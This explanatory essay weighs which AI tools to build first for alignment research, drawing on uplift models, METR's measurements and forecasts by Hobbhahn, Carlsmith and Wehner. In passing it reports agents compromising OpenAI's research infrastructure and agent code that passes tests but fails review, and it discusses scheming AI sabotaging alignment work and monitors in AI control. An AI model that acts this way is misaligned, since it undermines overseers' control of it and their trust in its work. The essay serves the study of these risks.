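# Which AI tools to build first for alignment and existential-risk research

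## What is being prioritised, and why does it matter now?

An existential risk is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Engineered pandemics and nuclear war are familiar candidates, and many researchers now add advanced AI. AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and to find out when they don't. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) includes oversight, honesty, robustness (predictable behaviour in new situations) and interpretability (understanding what goes on inside a model) in alignment. "AI safety" is a broader, less precise term that also covers computer security and the monitoring of AI systems in use.

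People who study alignment and existential risk increasingly use AI in their work, and some now build AI tools for the others. A model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a general-purpose system that a company trains and sells to the public. A tool combines a model with the software, data, instructions and working practices that fit it to one job. For example, a tool might consist of Claude with access to a team's experiment logs, a collection of well-run past experiments, and a rule that a person signs off on every conclusion. AI companies will keep improving the models whatever the safety field does, so the field's choices are mostly about the other parts of the tool.

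### What the work consists of

To understand what "speeding up research" means, we need to know how researchers spend their time. In a typical project, a researcher might suspect that a monitor, a second model that reads an AI system's actions and flags suspicious ones, misses more of them when the task is long. She reads about earlier attempts, chooses a comparison that would test her suspicion, writes the code and starts the runs. The next morning, the miss rate has gone up, and she has to work out whether the monitor really got worse or her code cut off the longer transcripts before the monitor read them. Then she writes up the result, debates it with colleagues and picks the next question.

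The research institute Epoch AI sorts such work into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. The time spent on each varies widely from person to person. In a 2022 survey of alignment researchers, one respondent said coding and debugging took up 70–75% of the time spent on interpretability. Another, who ran experiments in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), spent 50% of the time programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, and thought that developing ideas probably mattered most. A third spent 60% of the time thinking alone. An excellent coding assistant would therefore help the first respondent far more than the third.

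Scientists in general seem to delegate writing to AI more readily than choosing research questions. IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on a study by Anthropic, gives figures for 207,000 research sessions with Claude in August and September 2026. Writing and communication made up 32% of the sessions but take up 16% of researchers' working time, while ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of the sessions and take up 7.1% of the time. The comparison is rough because sessions and hours are different units and the scientists came from every field.

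### Pipeline automation and research automation

Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a useful distinction between pipeline automation and research automation in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025). In pipeline automation, AI carries out a procedure that humans designed. In research automation, AI also chooses questions, invents methods and interprets the results.

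Interpretability has examples of both. Researchers can break a model's internal activity into a great many "features", patterns that switch on for particular kinds of text. Someone then has to label each feature, for example as "legal language", by looking at the text that activates it. This procedure is known and repetitive, so a language model can do it for one feature after another, which is pipeline automation. It becomes research automation when an AI devises a different labelling method and rigorously compares it with the old one.

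Hobbhahn expected both kinds to arrive in stages. A pipeline starts with a simple protocol. Its builders make the protocol more sophisticated and feed in expert knowledge, then AI agents (models that act over many steps, running programs and reading the results) implement large pieces of it. Eventually the agents do the narrow conceptual work too, while humans steer and verify. Research automation climbs by length and independence:

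| Project the AI can handle | Quality of its new ideas |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes, well-scoped | Mostly useless |
| 4 hours, well-scoped | Hit-and-miss |
| 8 hours or more, even if nobody has scoped it well | Pretty useful |
| Months, even if nobody has scoped it well | As good as a top researcher's |

The two kinds overlap at the upper end. In the last stage of his pipeline for evaluations (tests of what a model can do or tends to do), the agents also work out which threats to test for, which is hard to distinguish from research.

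In 2025 Hobbhahn thought that many pipelines were ready for automation but doubted that the models of the day could manage research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced an automated "research intern" that can do tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are longer than the 8-hour rung on Hobbhahn's ladder requires. But OpenAI's definition covers well-defined tasks under human direction, while Hobbhahn's rung also requires useful ideas and work on projects that nobody has scoped well. A funder who looks only at the number of hours will therefore overrate how far research automation has got.

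### Protection before danger

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. For example, AI may one day help people design new pandemic viruses, and it may also help screen orders for synthetic DNA. Even if both are inevitable, it matters a great deal which comes first. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, bases much of its case on this point, because a gain of even a few months may be enough to reverse the order. Hobbhahn applies the same idea to AI itself and wants each generation of systems to be used immediately to help make the next one safe.

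A tool that doubles the speed of both alignment research and capability research (work on making AI more powerful) does not advance alignment in relative terms. It may leave the world worse off, because security hardware, laws and company habits would have half as long to adapt but would not change any faster.

Lermen argues that automation favours capability research, where progress is easier to score. The allocation of computing power also favours capabilities. Anthropic disclosed that in a sample week in July 2026, safety work received about 6% of the computing it used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing behind research that AI carried out. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story in The Business Times, adds that the company counted computing as capability work when it served both purposes equally, so the true shares may be somewhat higher. Even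 so, a general gain in research speed at such a company goes mostly to capabilities unless someone directs it elsewhere.

### From a wish list to working agents

In March 2022, a small group that wanted to build AI tools for alignment researchers asked the researchers what they would use. Only 22 answered. People had GPT-3 in mind, so the group told them to assume that the tools would work. Many liked the idea of a simulated version of their favourite alignment researcher who would comment on drafts, and they also wanted summaries of a literature they no longer had time to keep up with. They were less interested in a forum where GPT would write the posts. Some said coding and mathematics held them back, while one thought the biggest bottleneck was not knowing whether an idea was any good.

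The group had already raised much of what was debated later. It wanted to start early so that the interfaces, data and engineers would be in place when a much better model arrived. It planned to keep its tools private because it feared they would also speed up capability research. And it recognised that others were going to build some of the tools respondents suggested anyway, such as writing assistants modelled on the coding assistant Copilot.

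OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan set a more ambitious goal. As Lermen quotes it, the plan called for building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scaling it up with vast amounts of computing. People now use "automated alignment researcher" to mean an AI agent that proposes, runs and revises alignment experiments with little human help.

In March 2025 Forethought widened the list well beyond alignment. It proposed tools that help people anticipate problems (forecasting, fact-checking), tools that help them cooperate (negotiation, treaty verification) and tools aimed at a single risk, such as automated alignment research. It thought that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on this work immediately, and that more than half might sensibly do so later. In April 2025 Hobbhahn called for people to begin automating safety work. By mid-2026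 Anthropic had agents proposing and testing ideas on an open alignment problem, how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model. In September OpenAI said it had built an AI research intern.

### How much of the work AI does in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic report heavy use of AI agents in their own research, but all the figures are self-reported and both companies sell the agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation; before June, their total had been below the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly reads this as the amount of work that people hand to agents, which is weak evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace. Over half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range still needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made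 up a minimal fraction of their output. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that "leads" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work, and does none of it fully autonomously. Claude also wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to the company's filing for a stock-market listing, reported in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code goes into use without human changes.

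The one outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only that company. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main finding is that Anthropic's models now improve on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but calls that number very uncertain.

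Staff gave far larger estimates. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This ratio of output with AI to output without it is called uplift. METR gave these polls very little weight because of the small samples, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in judging their own speed-up. METR (2026) had partly set out these reasons in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey.

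Outsiders can't check the twofold figure properly either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, said in January that public knowledge of the subject depended almost entirely on what companies chose to release, and that is still largely true. The evidence suggests that AI carries out much of the work at both laboratories while people still set the direction, and that the organisation speeds up much less than its employees feel they do. METR's estimate also concerns capabilities, so safety research may not have sped up by the same factor.

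### The decision

Anyone who wants AI to do more safety research needs people, money and computing. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher, ranked by agent use, used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The 90th percentile was above $7,000 a day. Hobbhahn sketches a new organisation that would automate one piece of safety work for $2.5 million, including $1.5 million for computing. Many projects are candidates for such a grant, including a pipeline that builds evaluations, automated attacks that search a model for weaknesses, an agent that runs alignment experiments, and a forecasting assistant for people who work on strategy.

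AI models keep improving while people build these tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could rerun the code behind a published paper and confirm its results about 20% of the time on one benchmark, and that fifteen months later they had nearly saturated it. Hobbhahn expects AI systems as good as top safety researchers to make almost all of today's preparation obsolete, but he still wants it done for a head start of a few months or years.

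The people who build these tools could instead do direct work, meaning research on the risk itself. Building tools is capacity-building, like training staff, collecting data and securing computing budgets, and it helps only through the research it later makes possible. A funder or research group therefore has to decide which tools, if any, to pay for now, how many people to take off alignment experiments to build them, and what to leave to the market or to next year's models.

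## How much does a faster task speed up the research as a whole?

A tool that makes one task ten times as fast doesn't make research ten times as fast, because researchers spend much of their time on other tasks. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 16 of them on writing and debugging code and 24 on reading, thinking, checking results and talking to colleagues. (These numbers are invented.) A tool that makes her coding ten times as fast would cut the 16 hours to 1.6. The same work would then take 25.6 hours instead of 40, so she would be about 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if coding took no time at all, she would still need the other 24 hours, so she would be at most about 1.7 times as fast.

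This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. It matters a lot when choosing a second tool. Once she has the first, another tenfold gain in coding would save her less than an hour and a half a week, or 6%. A tool that only halved the time she spends on everything else would almost double her speed again. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

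### A formula for uplift

Amdahl's law assumes that she keeps doing the same mix of work, and she probably won't. If writing code takes her almost no time, she might test forty versions of her monitor instead of thinking hard about which four to test. Her gain then depends on how well the extra experiments make up for less thinking.

Thomas Kwa of METR used a formula that allows for this in a note of July 2026 on Anthropic's researchers:

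U = [b·g^(s−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(s−1))

U is the uplift, b is the share of working time that the task took up before AI, and g is how many times faster AI makes it. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily more of one kind of work can replace another. At s = 0, the two kinds of work can't replace each other at all, and Kwa compares them to left and right shoes. At high values, they replace each other easily, like butter and margarine.

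The formula comes from a standard economic model. Research output is Y = [b·c^r + (1−b)·n^r]^(1/r), where c and n are the amounts of coding and other work relative to what she did before AI, and r = (s−1)/s. She has a fixed number of hours, an hour of coding now yields g times as much code, and she divides her time so as to make Y as large as possible. U is the factor by which the best achievable Y has grown. For the researcher above, b = 0.4 and g = 10:

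| s | Can extra code replace other work? | Share of time she now spends on code | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 6% | 1.6 |
| 1 | To some extent | 40% | 2.5 |
| 2 | Easily | 87% | 4.6 |

At s = 0 the formula simplifies to 1/[(1−b) + b/g], which is Amdahl's law. At s = 1 the formula divides by zero, so we use its limit as s approaches 1, which is g^b.

The same tool could therefore speed up her research by a factor of 1.6 or 4.6, depending on how well extra experiments can replace thinking. This is much harder to measure than coding speed, and it probably differs between areas of research. Forty experiments can replace some thinking if an automatic score picks out the best monitor, but they help much less if she has to read every transcript herself.

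### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code as they did in earlier years. Kwa, who takes 2021–2024 as the baseline, tried to work out what this implies for research. He starts from the amount of code rather than the speed of coding because the amount already reflects how people have rearranged their time. If M is the factor by which code output has grown, then in his model M = g^s / U^(s−1). He sets M = 8 and b = 0.5, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and solves for the rest:

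| s | Coding speed-up needed | Share of time now spent on code | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers shift their time away from coding, so they must have become enormously faster at it to produce eight times as much, and that frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the day on it and a modest speed-up is enough. Both cases come out near 2.8 by coincidence, because the first-order effect of s on U vanishes when M is e², about 7.4, which is close to eight.

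The pure Amdahl case doesn't fit these data. With s = 0 and b = 0.5, researchers would have no use for more than twice the old amount of code, however little time it took to write. Kwa concludes that s is at least 0.5 at Anthropic, since a lower value would mean that people code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

The result depends far more on b, which Kwa holds fixed but acknowledges a thorough analysis should vary. With s = 1, a researcher who used to spend 30% of her time coding would get an uplift of 1.9 from eight times the code, and one who used to spend 70% would get 4.3. The alignment researchers in the 2022 survey differed widely in the share of their time they spent coding.

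All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was in 2024, and Kwa gives several reasons to doubt that. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, and when he models the two separately, the uplift drops to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also use more lines for the same function. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Taking 1.83 as a shaky central figure, he gets 4.4 times as much real code and an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1. People also write things that nobody needed, such as a web page that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and some may write more code because it has become fun.

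Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, not counting help on other tasks. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on a single metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has something like 2.5 times as much real code. The simplest version of the formula then gives an uplift of only 1.6. Rush's objection is hard to dismiss while nobody outside the company can inspect the code.

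An organisation also speeds up less than its researchers do, because it needs computing as well as labour. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, that the speed of research and development is roughly (labour)^0.55 × (computing)^0.45. With the same computing, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes the whole 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the overall speed would take an uplift of about 3.5. METR's later assessment of Anthropic gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, which is compatible with this but too wide to confirm it.

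Greenblatt himself is less impressed. In Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he guessed that at the start of April, engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic got as much done as if they worked 1.6 times as fast, but that AI progress overall was only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. The rest comes from larger training runs and more data. These are best guesses that he mostly doesn't argue for. They also describe AI companies, and a safety team that runs only small experiments probably depends less on computing power.

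### Why value and speed differ

Users of Anthropic's best internal model put their own gains at about twelvefold, well above these modest figures. Part of the gap may arise because they were estimating how much longer the same work would take without AI, rather than how much their research output had grown. If s = 1, the researcher with the coding tool still spends 16 hours a week on code, but now produces what used to take 160. Without AI, this week's work would have taken her 160 + 24 = 184 hours instead of 40, so she can honestly report that AI makes her 4.6 times as fast. But she would never have written most of that code without AI, and her research output has grown by a factor of 2.5.

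In May, METR (2026) named these quantities. "Uplift on old tasks" is the time saved on the work she did before AI, 1.6 in this example. "Uplift in value" is 2.5, and "uplift on new tasks" is 4.6. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the model behind them. Uplift in value lies between the other two, or equals them, if people divide their time sensibly and know how much AI helps with each task, but neither condition is certain to hold.

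The gap widens as tools improve. METR gives the example of an engineer who splits the day equally between documents and pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase). If AI makes the pull requests twice as fast, the gain is 33% on old tasks, 41% in value and 50% on new tasks. If AI makes them five times as fast, the gains are 67%, 124% and 200%. So the better a tool is, the less we learn from asking people how much longer their current work would have taken without it.

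METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it take little effort, and such tasks seem to be common. METR (2026) used an AI judge to review 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced with the coding agent Claude Code in January. The judge estimated that an experienced engineer without AI would have needed between 1.5 and 13 times as long as the staff actually spent. METR treats this as a soft upper limit on uplift. In a check on eight pull requests by one employee, work that the employee wouldn't have done without AI made up 47% of the estimated time.

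Epoch AI applied a similar method to 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of their working days on which they produced more than an unaided engineer could in 24 hours rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. This too is only an upper bound on the time saved, for the same reason. The AI judges often disagreed by a factor of two or more about the size of a given change.

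The same mistake can affect g in the formula. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that Claude raises productivity across the economy by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. But the 80% comes from tasks that people chose to bring to Claude, and other tasks in the same category may gain little. Anyone estimating a new tool's value should therefore measure the speed-up on a sample of the work people did before they had the tool, including the parts they wouldn't think of giving it.

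### Surveys and trials

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked how AI changed the value of their work in three ways, including how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and how many copies of themselves without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median multipliers for value ranged from 1.4 to 2, while the median for speed was 3. On one of the value questions, people put their multiplier at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026.

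The difference between value and speed is in the direction the theory predicts, but the numbers are shaky. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and many of the other respondents came through its staff's own contacts. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers and didn't. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could see public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong developers had been in METR's earlier trial.

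In that trial, from early 2025, sixteen experienced developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. According to Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR*, the predicted speed improvement was 24–40%. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. The slowdown is out of date, because the tools were much weaker than today's agents, but the misjudgement of about 40 percentage points is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

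METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one said he avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him twenty. The trial therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time, and its estimates of the time saved are probably too low.

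Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took. METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers its trial very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

One remedy METR is considering is to give everyone a fixed set of tasks. This would stop people from holding back the tasks they dread, but it would also prevent them from changing what they work on, so the trial would measure something closer to Amdahl's law than to uplift in value. It would still be a considerably better guide to choosing a tool than asking the tool's users.

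### What safety researchers say of their own work

None of these studies set out to measure safety research. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, say it is unclear whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, and recommend that companies start tracking the difference. For now, the evidence is mostly individual researchers' impressions.

The most instructive estimate is in *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, by a researcher who works on parameter decomposition, a kind of interpretability that tries to split a neural network's parameters into simpler parts. The researcher estimated that 6 to 12 months of better tools, with no improvement in the models, could make this work 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year before. The team had spent most of its time training toy models with many combinations of settings, examining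 the metrics, adjusting something and starting again. Agents could take over a few rounds of this at a time, while the humans reviewed the most interesting results and decided where to look next.

Two months later, after the team had moved from toy models to real ones, the researcher cut the estimate to 1.5–2 times. Runs that used to finish in under an hour now took more than three, the metrics were less clear, and more of the work was thinking about which variants made sense. In terms of the formula, the tools now affected a smaller share of the work and sped that share up by less. AI hadn't got worse in the meantime, so an estimate like this seems to hold only for one stage of one project, and a tool builder who tests only on toy models will be too optimistic.

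A commenter agreed that researchers waste a ridiculous amount of time on menial work, but found that work hard to hand over to agents and expected better infrastructure to help more. That's a fair challenge to proposals for AI tools, since the money could pay for ordinary software instead.

Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argues that most research agendas are held back by the difficulty of turning a vague worry into a precise question, such as defining "deceptive alignment" (a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals) well enough to test for it. He expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified technical work in alignment within 6 to 12 months of March 2026. In forming such questions, he expected roughly a twofold improvement from using AI as a sparring partner, and no leap within 18 months. If he is right, faster coding will soon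 add little, and people who can tell a good question from a bad one will become much more valuable.

These estimates of roughly 1.5 to 2 are close to what METR's survey found for value. I wouldn't call it confirmation.

 

### What remains slow

An agent can write the code for a three-hour training run in a few minutes, but the run still takes three hours. Teams can start many runs at once, but then they need more computing power. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The computing power available to its researchers had also grown a lot since 2025, so we can't tell from the record how much the agents contributed.

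Security problems can also slow research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down its model-training service after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with much tighter restrictions, and the compute used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit. Safety researchers who give agents wide access to their systems should expect similar delays.

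Then someone has to check the work. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real tasks from its first trial, the code often passed all the tests but very rarely passed a manual review. Agents have improved a lot since then, but in April 2026 Greenblatt still described code written with AI as sloppier, less reliable and less well understood. He doesn't consider this catastrophic for much of AI research, where experiments tend to be small and self-contained. It's more worrying when the result is a claim about safety. If a bug cuts off the long transcripts, our researcher will conclude that her monitor fails on long tasks, and coding faster won't reveal the mistake. Anthropic likewise describes work on fixing alignment failures as limited by researchers' time. It describes a slow loop in which researchers propose a method, run the experiment and check that the fix holds up in new situations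 without damaging the model's general abilities.

Fitting AI into an existing project also takes time. An agent that does well on a benchmark may lack information about the project, such as why the team stores its data in an odd format or which of last year's results turned out to be wrong. Africa reports that Anthropic blamed its remaining difficulties with automation on too little context and too few tools, and responded with shared documents and tools that its agents can use. Such delays can shrink as agents improve. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had problems with the company's infrastructure. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents got good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them.

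Tool builders can do a lot about missing context and awkward infrastructure, but little about how long a training run takes. Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic gets a larger speed-up than OpenAI partly because it has adapted its work better to AI, so two safety teams using the same model may also get quite different speed-ups.

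## Which kinds of alignment research can AI speed up most?

Researchers gain more from extra experiments when they can judge the results quickly, and some kinds of research are much easier to judge than others. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) suspects that the most basic obstacle to automating alignment research is the difficulty of checking AI's work, so he sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. When people can recognise good work, they can train a model to produce more of it. Even without training, they can see where a tool fails and fix it.

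### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Research is easiest to judge when progress can be measured with a number. For example, developers can measure how well a language model predicts internet text, and a change that improves the measurement is probably a good one. Carlsmith calls areas like this "number go up" domains. They include some alignment research, such as attempts to reduce how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tasks to get a better score.

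Biologists and physicists mostly have no such number, and Carlsmith thinks a lot of alignment research resembles their work. For example, if interpretability researchers believe that a few components of a model do its addition, they can switch those components off and see whether the model starts getting sums wrong. Their colleagues may still doubt the experiment's design or prefer another explanation, but rival explanations often make different, testable predictions. Scientists have a fairly strong record of reaching agreement this way. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over neuroscientists, since they can inspect and change the inside of a model and run it again.

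In conceptual research, people can only think and argue. Carlsmith's examples include threat models (accounts of how AI might cause a disaster), overall strategies, and early proposals for supervising powerful AI. When Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that two AI systems could debate in front of a human judge, the idea was conceptual. Researchers can now run such debates, so part of the question has become experimental. But a company deciding whether a new kind of system is safe to release can't wait for the decisive test, because a failed test might itself be a disaster.

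Carlsmith worries most about conceptual work, since people have a poor record of settling philosophical and political arguments. He admits that AI could be better at it than at experiments, because philosophy doesn't require waiting for training runs. In 2025 he already judged the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But people would still need a way to know when to trust the answers, however good the models get.

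How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work alignment needs. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that researchers can produce AI that safely matches the best human alignment researchers mostly through experiments. Experiments could also improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how often a person with AI help finds them. A commenter on *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* fears that success with experiments alone would set off rapid self-improvement in AI before anyone had a theory that still worked for superintelligence. The commenter thinks interpretability research is especially likely to do this. On that view, it is dangerous to start with the research that AI can speed up most easily. Trials of AI tools won't settle this disagreement, because it is about the alignment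 problem itself.

A real project usually mixes all three kinds. Africa lists five properties that make a task quicker to automate: people can check the output without much effort, the task is well specified, feedback comes fast, there is plenty of training data, and the task doesn't draw on many fields at once. Training a sparse autoencoder (the tool that breaks a model's activity into features) with given settings has nearly all of these properties, while working out what one of its features represents has fewer. Africa also expects AI to reach well-scoped mathematical and theoretical work perhaps 6 to 12 months later than experimental machine learning. On three of the five research agendas he considered, people said they hadn't yet found the right precise questions, so even a very good experimental agent would have had little to work on.

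### Which steps come first

In April 2025, Hobbhahn assessed how far automation could go in several areas of safety research, and he was most hopeful about evaluations. Anthropic showed in 2022 that language models could write large sets of test questions, and researchers now routinely have models write simple question-and-answer tests. Hobbhahn wanted models to build complex tests too, in which the model under study acts in a realistic environment over many steps. A pipeline would first learn from existing evaluations and expert advice. Later, agents would maintain perhaps a million scenarios around the clock, while humans decided which dangers to test for.

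Hobbhahn thought that building evaluations takes a much narrower skill than AI research in general, so specialised systems might manage it at least one generation of models earlier. An AI can write tests of what a model tends to do even if it is weaker than that model. To test what the model is able to do, a weaker AI would have to set problems that it can't solve itself, which works best when a program can verify the answers.

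In red-teaming, people attack a model to find its weaknesses before someone else does. The objective is clear because an attack either produces the forbidden behaviour or doesn't. Hobbhahn also expected red-teaming to be easier to automate than general AI research. Agents could soon use human-designed procedures to run many attacks of known kinds and learn where a particular model is weak. Inventing entirely new strategies would require better models.

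He expected large gains in monitoring research early on, with almost no new insight needed. An agent can try many variations of a monitor's instructions, its training data or the way several monitors vote together. The main obstacle is a shortage of varied, realistic situations to test monitors in. Ideally, each situation would involve a complicated task but allow a simple check afterwards of whether the misbehaviour had happened. He expected humans to be needed for longer in setting up training where a monitor and an attacker improve against each other, because that takes more experience.

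Interpretability tasks vary the most in how easily AI can automate them. Besides labelling features, AI can search for circuits (groups of components that work together) when humans specify the method, and can check how often a feature activates on the wrong text. Trying several mathematical variants of a sparse autoencoder is also mostly a matter of execution. Inventing a better labelling method is harder to automate. The hardest task to automate is inventing an entirely new approach, such as the parameter decomposition that the researcher in the previous section worked on. Hobbhahn expected this to be much harder to automate than the typical capability project, partly because people had struggled for about five years to agree on how to evaluate new approaches to interpretability.

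His difficult group also included scalable oversight (methods that help people supervise AI whose work they can't fully judge), model organisms (models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it), and the science of why deep learning works. Pipelines would help little there for now, because these fields mostly need ideas. He advised people to write down well-scoped projects for later models to carry out, and to work out how they would recognise a better method.

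These judgements are eighteen months old, and agents now do some of what he expected to come later. But his view that interpretability has both easy and hard parts still looks right. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, September 2026) reported that agents nearly matched an expert reference at finding features that pick out a concept, but fell far behind it at finding features that steer what the model writes. The agents could measure a feature's activations during their search but couldn't test how well it steered the model, which may explain part of the difference.

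### A forecast for ten areas

In *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (January 2026), Jan Wehner, a technical governance researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, forecasts the order in which ten areas of machine-learning research would become ten times as fast as they are today. He gives no dates. A tenfold speedup is far beyond the gains people measure now, and by Amdahl's law it requires AI to speed up at least nine-tenths of the work. Wehner says his conclusions would be roughly the same for any factor between 2 and 30.

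Five of the areas are safety research and five are capability research. He scored each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores meaning that AI can speed the area up more easily. He based his scores on a skim of papers and AI-written reports about the daily work in each area. For insight, he also had a small Claude model rate ten papers per area, and for training data, he counted papers on Google Scholar. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own scores and averaged everything, weighting his judgement against the three models combined at 5 to 3. The exercise took about a week.

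The table shows his weights and the average score on each factor. The last column is calculated from his scores by multiplying the difference between the averages by the weight, then dividing by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
| Needs labour more than computing | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |
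| Needs engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate it | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Little risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Training data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |

Sabotage would come from a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers. It might do honest work on capabilities but ruin alignment research, which is why the safety areas score so low on that row.

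AI control, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they want to, shows how the totals come about. Monitoring is one of its main methods. Wehner gives it 6.25 for task length, 6.06 for insight, 2.00 for data, 4.38 for feedback, 8.12 for computing, 1.00 for sabotage and 4.62 for incentive. Multiplied by their weights, these come to 6.25 + 9.09 + 0.40 + 10.95 + 20.30 + 0.40 + 2.31 = 49.70, and dividing by 8.6 gives 5.78. The other nine areas work out in the same way:

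| Area | Feedback | Total | Total without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolding (software that lets a model act) | 7.50 | 7.35 | 7.29 |
| Training and running models more efficiently | 9.12 | 7.09 | 6.25 |
| Making and selecting training data | 6.00 | 6.22 | 6.31 |
| Post-training (shaping a model after its main training) | 7.38 | 6.21 | 5.73 |
| *Evaluations of dangerous capabilities* | 3.62 | 5.93 | 6.87 |
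| *AI control* | 4.38 | 5.78 | 6.35 |
| *Interpretability* | 3.88 | 5.53 | 6.21 |
| Better algorithms for the main training run | 7.50 | 5.37 | 4.50 |
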